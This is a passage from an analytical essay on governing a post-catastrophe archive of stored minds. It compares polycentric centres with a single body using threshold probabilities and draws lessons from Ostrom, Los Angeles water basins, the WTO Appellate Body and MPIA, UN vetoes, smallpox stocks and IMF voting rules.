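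Ostrom's eight principles apply fairly well to relations between the centres. Monitoring is the most useful one to copy, and strong evidence supports it. A restoration authority could appoint its own version of a watermaster to publish how many minds each centre had restored, on what machines, and in what order. A power meter can show that a centre is using more electricity than it reports, but not whether it is running a thousand permitted people or a thousand copies of one, so inspectors would also need access to the machines.

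Small initial penalties suit small offences, such as a late report or a week of excess power use, but not a centre's exploitation of the minds it has woken. Ostrom describes a Japanese village in a severe drought where one broken dike could have ruined everybody, so all the adult men patrolled together every night until the danger passed. Penalties must also fall on the right people. Cutting a centre's electricity would punish the minds running there. Reducing the number it may restore next year would not harm anyone already awake, but people in storage would wait longer unless another centre took them.

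Low-cost dispute resolution also applies here, provided the parties know what will happen if they can't agree. In Raymond Basin, they knew a court would decide, and not being able to predict its judgment helped bring them to an agreement. After a catastrophe there may be no court, but the founders could provide that if two centres can't settle a dispute over machines within a month, a panel from the third will divide the machine time between them. Nesting authority at different levels also makes sense. A centre can choose its own engineers and building, while decisions about a shared power grid need a body that includes everyone who draws on it.

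Matching benefits to contributions would be risky. If a centre that supplied half the electricity could choose who filled half the places, depositors from rich countries would be restored first. Centres should share costs in proportion to what they can pay and leave the order of restoration to the lottery.

Ostrom's principle that most people affected by the rules can help to change them fails most seriously here, because almost all of those people are in storage and have only the substitutes for a vote described earlier. Cox and colleagues found six successful cases without such participation, compared with 20 that had it, so an arrangement can survive without it. But an arrangement can last while treating people badly. For example, three centres could monitor each other honestly and settle every dispute within a week, while agreeing never to restore anyone who was poor.

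Even in Los Angeles, the negotiators were mainly people with wells. Households that drank the water depended on companies and city officials to speak for them, but they could at least complain or vote. Stored minds can do neither, so the ban on deleting anyone's last backup should bind all the centres, even if they unanimously agree to lift it. As more people wake, they can help change the remaining rules, so Ostrom's principle that people affected by rules should have a say in changing them applies better each year.

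### Three centres compared with one body

Suppose the nine holders form three centres with three holders each, and any two holders at a centre can open its copy. If each holder has a 30% chance of surviving, a centre has a 21.6% chance of being able to act. The chance that at least one of three can act is

1 − (1 − 0.216)³ = 0.518

A faction with a 10% chance of controlling each holder has a 2.8% chance of controlling a given centre and an 8.2% chance of controlling at least one of the three. The table compares this arrangement with single bodies from the earlier table on thresholds and with rules that require more centres to agree. Those rules work like the earlier key-splitting rules for three blocs. The table assumes that each holder's fate is independent of the others'.

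| Arrangement | Can act if each holder has a 90% chance of surviving | At 50% | At 30% | Faction can restore minds if it has a 10% chance of controlling each holder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One body, any five of nine | 99.9% | 50.0% | 9.9% | 0.09% |
| One body, any three of nine | over 99.99% | 91.0% | 53.7% | 5.3% |
| Three centres, any one can act | over 99.99% | 87.5% | 51.8% | 8.2% |
| Three centres, two must agree | 99.8% | 50.0% | 12.0% | 0.23% |
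| Three centres, all must agree | 91.8% | 12.5% | 1.0% | 0.002% |

In a severe disaster, when each holder has a 30% chance of surviving, three independent centres are about five times as likely as a single 5-of-9 body to be able to act. They are also about 90 times as likely to be captured by a faction. Replacing the single body with three centres is worthwhile in such a disaster unless capture is more than about five times as bad as deadlock. In ordinary times, when each holder has a 90% chance of surviving, it is worthwhile only if deadlock is at least about 93 times as bad as capture.

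The second row weakens the case for several centres, because a single 3-of-9 body does better than three independent centres in both disaster columns and is also harder to capture. Any three surviving members of the single body can form a quorum wherever they are, but three independent centres with one survivor each cannot act. If survival were all that mattered, a low threshold would be a simpler solution than several centres.

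Separate centres are useful mainly because they can disagree. Nine holders who read the same mistaken report may all refuse a good restoration, and if they form the only body, nobody else can approve it. If each of three centres independently has a 20% chance of wrongly refusing a person, the chance that all three refuse is 0.8%. Separate centres can also have their own disks, software and staff, so one fault need not affect everybody. A captured centre controls only its own machines, so the other two can still restore people, though this does little to help those the captured centre has already woken.

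The results change if the holders at each centre are lost or captured as a group, perhaps because they share a city. If each centre has a 30% chance of surviving intact, at least one of the three survives 65.7% of the time. But if a faction has a 10% chance of capturing all the holders at each centre, it captures at least one centre 27.1% of the time. Dispersing each centre's three holders among different cities and governments would reduce that risk but make meetings harder.

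Requiring two centres to agree is safer in ordinary times. The founders could also allow a lone centre to act after two years of silence from the others, which would raise the chance that some centre could act in the worst disaster back to 51.8%. The chance of capture would be between 0.23% and 8.2%, depending on how easily a faction that held one centre could silence the other two.

### Waking the same person twice

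Centres that don't consult each other would soon restore many people more than once. Suppose three centres hold copies of the same million backups, and each restores 10,000 at random in its first year. About 300 people will wake at more than one centre. By the time each centre has restored half the archive, half of all depositors will have been restored at two or more centres, while an eighth will not have been restored at all.

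A shared register could keep two centres from restoring the same person, but it is least likely to work when people most need it. Before restoring someone, a centre would enter that person's name, and the others would not restore them unless the entry expired. Two centres should have to confirm each entry, because one acting alone could reserve the whole archive for itself. However, if each holder has a 30% chance of surviving, there is only a 12% chance that two centres will be left to confirm anything, and even then a broken cable could cut them off from each other.

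The founders can prevent most duplicates, without the centres having to communicate, by publishing one random order for the whole archive beforehand. The first centre would take names 1, 4, 7 and so on, the second would take 2, 5, 8, and the third 3, 6, 9. Each list would be a fair sample, and no name would appear on two lists. To draw households instead of individuals, the founders could number the households in the same way.

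If a centre is silent for long enough, the others have to take over its list. They should start from the bottom, because the silent centre may still be operating but cut off. A million names split into three lists gives about 333,000 each. If the silent centre were restoring 10,000 people a year from the top while the others together restored 10,000 a year from the bottom, they would not reach the same names for nearly 17 years, which should be long enough to repair the connection.

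Some people will be restored twice anyway. The centres should not switch off either person, since each has woken, formed new memories, and may want to go on living. Both would remember the same wedding and the same house. A depositor could say in advance how to divide her property if two copies of her woke, with equal shares as the possible default. No rule can divide a marriage this way, so the spouse and both copies would have to work that out themselves. The centre that ignored the register should provide the second person's machine out of its own future places, so that nobody else loses a turn.

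### Races, easy centres and stolen copies

A centre that expects hardware to run out has a reason to wake its own country's people before other centres wake theirs. This resembles the pumping race, but a running mind is much harder to remove than a well. Elinor Ostrom and two colleagues studied a similar temptation in the laboratory. Each of eight people had tokens to invest in either a safe market or a shared resource that paid less as others used it more. The group did best with a total of 36 tokens in the shared resource. Standard theory predicted that selfish players would put in 64, and people who couldn't talk to each other put in even more. When the experimenters let them talk, they overused it less.

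Talking would probably help the centres too, but they have more at stake than players in a laboratory. They should fix each centre's share of the machines and electricity before a catastrophe, and state that restoring people early creates no right to a larger share. A conditional agreement like West Basin's could reassure a centre that it would not be the only one holding back. But the rules should forbid the sale of places. In Raymond Basin, most small producers eventually sold their water rights to water companies. If centres could sell places, the richest might end up controlling most restorations. A centre with idle machines could instead lend them to the next person on another centre's list.

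Having several centres lets applicants look for the one most likely to approve a restoration. A standard argument for having many local governments is that residents who dislike a town's services can move to another, but a stored mind can't move. Relatives, creditors or factions would choose where to apply, and their interests may differ from the mind's. If each of three centres independently has a 5% chance of approving a particular bad restoration in good faith, an applicant who tries all three succeeds 14.3% of the time. Requiring two of the three to approve reduces this to 0.7%, but if each has a 20% chance of refusing a good restoration, the same rule blocks it 10.4% of the time.

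Common minimum standards for hardware and evidence would reduce the differences between centres. Each centre should also record its refusals, with reasons, in the shared register. Another centre should be able to approve the same request only after publicly answering those reasons. This preserves the chance of a second opinion, which is a large part of the reason for having several centres. Restoring someone ahead of her place in the order should require approval from two centres, because that is the request a faction is most likely to make.

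Keeping copies at three sites also makes theft more likely. If each copy has a 1% chance of being stolen each year, the chance that at least one is stolen within 30 years is 26% with a single copy and 60% with three. Encryption still protects the contents, but a thief who then corrupts two of the three holders at that centre could read everyone's backup.

The centres could limit this by each storing the whole archive but keeping only the keys to its own list. Capturing one centre would then expose a third of the depositors instead of all of them. Each centre would also need emergency shares for the other two lists, usable only after a waiting period, because otherwise the destruction of one centre would make a third of the archive unreadable. A thief could use those shares too, so the founders would have to accept some extra risk of theft in return for a better chance of rescue.

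### Power and favourable conditions

In 2019, Tiffany Morrison and colleagues criticised research on polycentric environmental governance for paying too little attention to power. Bodies can be formally equal while one sets the agenda or controls what the rest need. Some critics reviewed by Cox and colleagues similarly objected that local elites or outside officials can take control of participatory processes while the formal procedures stay in place. The West Basin producers saw this danger when they considered joining a district with Central Basin, which was larger, richer and upstream. They asked for electoral boundaries that would mix voters from both basins, so that one basin could not outvote the other.

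For an archive, the powerful centre would probably be the one with the working power station. The other two could have equal votes and still need its cooperation for every restoration. A defender of polycentric governance can reply that a single authority also has powerful members, and leaves everyone else with no alternative. The replenishment district near Los Angeles could resist a price rise because there was another supplier. The reply therefore works only if each centre has its own machines and electricity, or can get them elsewhere, and that independence may cost more than the extra holders do.

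Keith Carlisle and Rebecca Gruby, also in 2019, argued that having several centres is not enough. They set out conditions that help such a system work, including shared rules, ways to hold the centres accountable, and ways to resolve conflicts. In Los Angeles, the courts worked, the state paid a third of the watermaster's costs, government engineers supplied surveys, and producers in neighbouring basins could learn from one another over two decades. Survivors of a catastrophe might have none of this help, and the disks might fail before a 16-year lawsuit ended.

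Central Basin finished much sooner than West Basin because it settled its terms first, so West Basin's delay is partly a reason to prepare. The founders could agree on the order, the shares of machines and the register before any disaster, then practise with dummy files and broken connections. If the centres can't keep to those rules in a rehearsal, a single body with a low emergency threshold would be better.

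## Bringing states in: lessons from multilateral institutions

Hawthorne accepted West Basin's pumping limits because a California court ordered it to. No court could do the same to a government that holds a share of an archive's key. If that government refuses to vote or release its share, the others can criticise it, sanction it or offer it a deal, but they can't force it to cooperate.

Governments can also refuse to fill seats. A split key stops a host government from reading the backups, but the government can still cut off the power, turn inspectors back at the airport or wipe the disks. The founders may need states anyway, because every large data centre is on some state's territory, and states control power grids and usually outlast companies. Several international bodies have faced these problems for decades.

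### An appeals body with no judges

The World Trade Organization (WTO) settles trade disputes in two stages. A panel hears the case, and either side can then appeal to the Appellate Body. This body has seven seats and assigns three members to each case. The WTO's *Understanding on Rules and Procedures Governing the Settlement of Disputes*, the treaty behind this system, gives members four-year terms, renewable once. It requires governments to fill vacancies as they arise, but it sets no deadline and gives no one else the power to fill them if governments don't. Appointments need consensus, so any government at the meeting can block one by formally objecting.

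The United States blocked one reappointment to the WTO Appellate Body in 2016 and has blocked every appointment since 2017. As terms expired, the body shrank to three members, and two of their terms ended on 10 December 2019. It has heard no new appeals since. Its last member left about a year later, according to *Developments Around the WTO Appellate Body*, a summary by Japan's trade ministry (METI).

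A case requires three members. If each of the seven seats had independently had an even chance of being empty, there would have been a 77% chance of having enough members. But every seat depended on one government's consent, so that government could empty them all. Staggered terms protect against capture, but here they only made the collapse gradual.

The Appellate Body had a rule that let departing members finish their cases. But the Lowy Institute reported that one of the two members leaving in December 2019 had declined to stay on, and the United States considered the rule illegal. The USTR's *Report on the Appellate Body of the World Trade Organization* (2020) argues that only the member governments could extend a term, and that the body had given itself this power in its working procedures. India had made much the same objection in 1996. Judges of the International Court of Justice also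 stay until someone replaces them, but the court's founding statute requires it.

The United States objected to much more than that rule. The treaty allows at most 90 days for an appeal, but the US trade office calculates that appeals after 2011 took 133 days on average, excluding two long disputes about aircraft. The office also accuses the Appellate Body of inventing obligations that governments never accepted. Other governments dispute much of this account, but it helps explain why a state might prefer an Appellate Body with no members to one it distrusts.

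A government that loses before a WTO panel can now "appeal into the void". A panel's ruling normally takes effect unless every government, including the winner, agrees to reject it. An appeal suspends the ruling, which then stays suspended because there is nobody to hear the appeal. *Dispute resolution, digital trade and small business form key focus for WTO* (Mail & Guardian, 2026) reports that the head of the WTO's legal affairs division counted 25 such appeals, four of them in the past year, though it is unclear what period his total covers. *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional* (Kanth, 2026) reports that in February 2026 the United States appealed a ruling on its tax credits to the Appellate Body, which it was keeping empty.

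On 24 November 2026, 132 of the WTO's 166 members proposed for the 102nd time to start filling the vacant seats on its Appellate Body. The WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026) reports that the United States refused again, citing 56 examples of overreach by the body between 2000 and 2019. The United States also said the body should not return to full operation while governments were still discussing reform.

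### The arrangement built around it

The treaty also lets any two governments take a dispute to arbitration by mutual agreement, and the United States can't block that. In 2020 a group of members used this provision to set up a substitute appeals process. Under the *Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement Pursuant to Article 25 of the DSU* (2020), known as the MPIA, participants promise to send appeals in disputes with each other to three arbitrators from a pool of ten.

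The MPIA applies whenever the Appellate Body has fewer than three members on the day a panel gives the parties its final report. A party that wants to appeal must ask the panel to suspend its work before the report goes to other WTO members, and then file within 20 days. A party that does nothing counts as having agreed not to appeal. The arbitrators aim to decide within 90 days, and their award is final. Any WTO member can join, and the arrangement ends when the Appellate Body works again.

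The WTO's interim appeal arrangement, the MPIA, had resolved two appeals by March 2026. Pauwelyn (2023) examines the first, a December 2022 award on Colombia's duties on frozen fries, in *The WTO's Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement (MPIA)*. The second came in 2025 and concerned China's enforcement of intellectual property rights, according to the law-firm site International Arbitration. Cambodia became the 62nd participant in September 2026, and the group now covers 60.4% of world trade, according to European Commission figures reported in The Brussels Times' *EU welcomes Cambodia to WTO arbitration scheme*.

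The MPIA's record of two appeals in six years looks thin. In an EIN Presswire release, *DG cites MPIA as "practical, confidence-building bridge" pending dispute reform deal*, the WTO's director-general argues that the real success is participants' commitment not to appeal into the void. This is plausible but hard to measure, because there is no record of the appeals that participants chose not to file.

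The arrangement can't help a government in a dispute with the United States, which hasn't joined. It also keeps part of the original weakness, because participants choose the pool of arbitrators by consensus and any one of them could block replacements. Still, it may have to last, since Sumana and Van den Bossche (2025), in *The MPIA and the Future of WTO Dispute Settlement*, expect the Appellate Body to remain out of action for years.

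### Vetoes in the Security Council

The UN Security Council has fifteen members and can impose sanctions or authorise force. Its decisions need nine votes, and any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto a decision unless it is procedural.

Suppose each of the fifteen members independently has a 90% chance of supporting a good proposal and otherwise votes against it. Under a 9-of-15 rule, the proposal would fail about 0.03% of the time if no member had a veto, and 41% of the time if five members did.

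The wording of a veto rule matters a great deal if a state may stop participating. The UN Charter requires the "concurring votes" of the Security Council's permanent members, which seems to mean that all five must vote yes, but in practice an abstention doesn't block a decision. In June 1950, while the Soviet Union was boycotting the Council in a dispute over China's seat, the Council recommended military help for South Korea. The Soviet government called the decision illegal.

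An archive's founders should specify in writing whether states must consent to a restoration or only have a right to object. If five states must each consent, and each independently has an even chance of surviving, the chance that all five will still exist is only about 3%. If they only have a right to object, the disappearance of a state doesn't block the restoration.

When the Soviet delegate returned in August 1950, he could veto further Security Council action. In November the General Assembly, where every UN member has one vote, responded with the Uniting for Peace resolution. If a veto keeps the Council from dealing with a threat to peace, the Assembly can take up the matter and recommend measures, including armed force against an aggressor. Today nine Council members or a majority of all UN members can call an emergency session within 24 hours, and nobody can veto the call because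 it is a procedural decision.

The UN General Assembly can only recommend, and the results have depended on whether a powerful state wanted the same thing. In 1956, after Britain and France vetoed Security Council action on the Suez crisis, the Assembly called for a ceasefire and created the first armed UN peacekeeping force. Both countries withdrew from Egypt, though American pressure on the pound probably had more effect than the vote. That November the Assembly also called on the Soviet Union to leave Hungary, and the Soviet Union ignored it. In March 2022, 141 states voted to demand that Russia withdraw from Ukraine, with five against, but Russia did not withdraw.

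A more modest reform followed in April 2022. The Assembly must now debate any veto by a permanent member within ten working days, unless it is already holding an emergency session on the subject. The state that cast the veto gets priority on the speakers' list. The first debate, that June, concerned Chinese and Russian vetoes of new sanctions on North Korea. These public debates put pressure on governments to explain their vetoes but do not overturn them. In September 2025 the United States vetoed a demand for a ceasefire in Gaza that all fourteen other Council members supported.

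Vetoes are especially damaging to anything that needs regular renewal. A panel of experts had monitored the sanctions on North Korea since 2009 under a mandate that the Security Council had to keep extending. In March 2024 thirteen members voted to extend it, but Russia vetoed the extension, and the panel closed a month later. If the mandate had run until the Council voted to end it, any permanent member that wanted to keep the panel could have vetoed its closure. Eleven governments later set up their own monitoring team, which can publish its findings but has no UN mandate.

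### The last smallpox virus

Smallpox is a rare case of an assembly deciding whether to keep something that is stored and can multiply. The World Health Assembly, where the member states of the World Health Organization (WHO) meet, declared the disease eradicated in 1980. By 1984 laboratories had destroyed or handed over all known stocks of the virus except those of two countries. The American stock is at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in Atlanta. The Russian stock was in Moscow until 1994 and is now at Vector, a laboratory in Siberia.

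| Year | What happened to the plan for destruction |
|---|---|
| 1990 | WHO advisers propose a deadline at the end of 1993, which later moves to June 1995 |
| 1996 | The Assembly recommends destruction on 30 June 1999 |
| 1999 | The Assembly lets both sites keep the virus for research until 2002 at the latest |
| 2002 | It extends this permission without a final date |
| 2007 | It asks for a major review of the research in 2010 |
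| 2011 | It reaffirms the goal of destruction and postpones the choice of a date to 2014 |
| 2014 | Delegates can't agree on a date |
| 2019 | The Assembly discusses the stocks again, without setting a date |

Supporters of destroying the remaining smallpox stocks fear that the virus could escape. The last person known to have died of smallpox, in 1978, was a woman who worked above a smallpox laboratory in Birmingham, England. Scientists have sequenced the genomes of many strains, so much of the research no longer needs live virus. Countries without stocks share the danger of a release but have no control over how the virus is stored.

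Supporters of keeping the smallpox virus reply that new drugs and vaccines need testing against the real virus, especially as there are no patients left to test them on. By 2014 most of the WHO's scientific advisers saw no further need for live virus in developing vaccines or diagnostic tests, which left drug development as the main scientific reason to keep it. Keeping the virus is also a precaution against undeclared samples. In 2014 staff clearing a storeroom near Washington found forgotten vials from the 1950s, two of which still contained live smallpox virus.

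In 2018 Canadian researchers published how they had built horsepox, a virus related to smallpox, from DNA they had bought. This weakens the arguments both for destroying the smallpox stocks and for keeping them. If a laboratory could remake smallpox, destroying the stocks would improve safety less than it once would have, and keeping them would provide less insurance.

None of this justifies destroying backups, because a virus has no interest in surviving and nobody could rebuild a lost mind from a published genome. But the way the Assembly kept postponing its decision is a warning. It granted a series of temporary extensions, each tied to unfinished research, and never chose to keep the virus permanently. The countries that wanted to keep the virus were also the ones doing that research. A host state could keep minds in storage in the same way. It might repeatedly ask for two more years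 to finish a security review, and if it also conducted the review, nobody else could say when the review was complete.

WHO teams inspect both laboratories about every two years and publish their findings, and a WHO committee oversees research with live virus. This is a good model for an archive because it gives other states regular information about a site they don't control. But it depends on the hosts' consent. In January 2025 the United States gave notice that it would leave the WHO a year later. The vials stay in Atlanta after withdrawal, but inspectors need permission from a government outside the WHO. The Security Council couldn't order either country to open its laboratory or destroy its stock, because both can veto its resolutions.

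### A veto by share of votes

The United States can veto the most important decisions of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries in financial trouble, although no clause gives it a veto by name. These decisions, such as changing members' financial contributions or amending the Fund's charter, need 85% of the total votes. A member's votes depend mainly on its contribution. The United States has about 16.5% of the votes, so all the other members together have only about 83.5%. As the American share fell over the decades, amendments raised the required majority from 80% to 85%, which preserved the veto.

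In December 2010 the IMF's governors approved a doubling of contributions and a shift of votes towards emerging economies. The reform took effect only in January 2016 because the US Congress did not approve it until the month before, although the American administration had supported it throughout. A state's promise may therefore depend on a legislature that the other members can't bargain with, which adds to the usual difficulty of reaching a high majority.

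Under the 85% rule, an absent member also counts as a vote against. If states with more than 15% of the votes disappeared, the remaining members could not amend the charter. The WTO's consensus rule doesn't have this problem, since only a government at the meeting can object.

A restoration authority could create such a veto by accident. Suppose it gave states votes in proportion to the electricity they supplied and required 85% of the vote to change the rules. A state that supplied a sixth of the electricity could block any change. If a disaster destroyed that state, the remaining states still couldn't change the rules, because they would hold only five-sixths of the votes, or about 83%.

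### Would powerful states join without a veto?

Defenders of vetoes argue that powerful states would otherwise stay out or leave, and that a body without those states could pass resolutions but do little else. When smaller countries objected to the veto at the UN's founding conference in 1945, US senator Tom Connally tore up a copy of the draft Charter to show that defeating the veto would do the same. The UN's predecessor, the League of Nations, had struggled without the United States.

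No permanent member has left the UN, which fits the argument, and the Soviet boycott of 1950 lasted less than seven months. The League of Nations fits less well, because Japan, Germany and Italy left even though it required unanimity for most decisions, which gave every member of its council a veto.

Before 1995, a state that lost a trade dispute could block the panel's ruling against it. The treaty that created the WTO removed this veto. The United States stayed in the organisation, but used the remaining veto over appointments to regain much of what it had given up. This suggests that if founders deny a powerful state a direct way to object, it will look for an indirect one, and that it may obstruct the institution rather than leave.

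The United States gave notice to leave the WHO, which gives no state a formal veto, but this lends little support to the defenders of vetoes. The American government's stated reasons included the WHO's handling of COVID-19 and the size of US payments. A veto over the smallpox stocks would have addressed neither complaint, and the Assembly had never tried to force the United States to destroy its stocks.

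The argument therefore has some force for an archive, mostly when a state controls something the others need. A state with the only working power grid may be worth a large concession. But it doesn't need a veto over every restoration to protect itself. The founders could give it the right to refuse restorations on its own territory, which it already has in practice, and the right to leave after a notice period. Some governments would reject that offer. If the others can manage without a government's machines, it is probably better to let that government stay out than to give it a veto.

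### Clauses for a founding treaty

Suppose nine states each hold a key share, and restoration requires any six of the nine. The cases suggest several clauses the founders should agree on before any catastrophe.

The treaty should require representatives to stay until someone replaces them. The Appellate Body relied on its own working procedures to let members keep serving after their terms ended, which gave the United States grounds to call the practice illegal. Each representative should also accept this duty on appointment and have a named alternate, since a representative can still refuse to stay, as one Appellate Body member did in December 2019. Under this rule, a state that likes the current representatives gains by blocking their successors, so extended service needs an end date.

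Empty seats should fill by default when that date arrives. The WTO has such a rule for panels, which hear cases first. If the parties can't agree on the panellists within 20 days, either can ask the director-general to choose them. An archive's founders might hesitate to give one official that power, since a catastrophe could kill the official or leave them under a host state's control. Each state could instead nominate several candidates in advance, from home and abroad. If it left its seat empty for 60 days, a lottery among its nominees would fill it.

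A lottery can't deliver the missing state's key share, however. The others can replace it only while at least six of them cooperate.

The treaty should also state what happens if governments do nothing. WTO rulings take effect unless every member rejects them, and an MPIA participant that stays silent gives up its appeal. By contrast, the WTO's 1998 agreement not to charge customs duties on electronic transmissions, such as software downloads, lapsed on 30 March 2026 when members did not reach consensus on it, the Mail & Guardian reports. Like the mandate of the experts on North Korea, it ended without a vote to end it.

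Inspections of an archive should continue without needing renewal, as maintenance does. A postponement of restoration should lapse on a fixed date, like any other pause, but restoration should never happen by default. The holders would have to vote again in public, after someone other than the host had reported on whether the original reason still applied. If they refused restoration, a debate within ten working days, as the General Assembly now holds after a veto, would take little effort and put their reasons on record.

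Willing states should be able to proceed without the others, within limits. Sixty WTO members have agreed to ban duties on electronic transmissions among themselves, and the MPIA binds only those who join. Both arrangements work because the participants can carry them out without the other members' help. Under a 6-of-9 rule, however, five willing states can't open a single backup in an archive. They could still prepare hardware, repair disks and publish inspection reports. States that ran their own centre in a polycentric system could also restore people from that centre's list.

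Such a group should use only its own machines, follow the published order and admit any state that accepts its terms. While the other states are present and refusing, the group should not be able to use the fallback that lets fewer holders act after a long silence.

No state that holds an archive should also have a veto over decisions about it. The United States and Russia have each held a smallpox stock while being able to veto any Security Council action on it. A host state can already block what happens on its own soil, so complete copies should be kept in other countries to prevent any one host from blocking a restoration alone.

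This clause has to cover indirect vetoes like the one at the IMF. Under 6-of-9, any four holders can block a restoration, so no government should control four seats, whether through its own institutions or through allies that always vote with it. Hosts may want something in return for the expense and the risk of attack. Money or the right to inspect the other sites would be reasonable, but earlier places in the queue for their citizens would not.

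### When the states themselves collapse

The WTO, the UN, the WHO and the IMF all depend on functioning states. They need officials who answer letters, delegates who can reach meetings, and governments that will probably still exist next year to keep their promises. An archive's rules would have to work after an event that may have removed all of these conditions. A deadline of 60 days or ten working days is little use if nobody can convene the meeting.

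Collapse also raises the question of who speaks for a state. The UN has dealt only with milder versions of this problem, in which at least one claimant was a working government. After losing the Chinese civil war in 1949, the government in Taiwan kept China's seat until an Assembly vote in 1971. When the Soviet Union dissolved in 1991, Russia told the UN in writing that it would continue the Soviet membership, and it took the seat without a vote. After a catastrophe, a general, an exiled minister and a city council might all claim the same state's vote, and none of them might be able to enter the building where its key share is stored.

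The treaty could reduce this problem by giving each share to a named institution, such as a national library, and listing its successors. If two claimants remained after a set period, the other holders could count the seat as absent rather than as a vote for or against. An outside body would have to recognise that a dispute existed, and the investigators who certify that the catastrophe is over seem the best candidates, though their own seats would need the same protection.

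Delay also harms an archive more than it harms the other bodies. Exporters lose money while an appeal goes unheard, and governments can leave a frozen virus where it is for another decade, but an archive with failing disks cannot wait that long. Softer pressures on governments, such as a public debate, a critical inspection report or the loss of a trading partner, work only if other governments are there to apply them. If only two or three states survive, the one with the electricity may have little reason to care what the others think, and copies held abroad will then protect the stored minds better than any voting rule.
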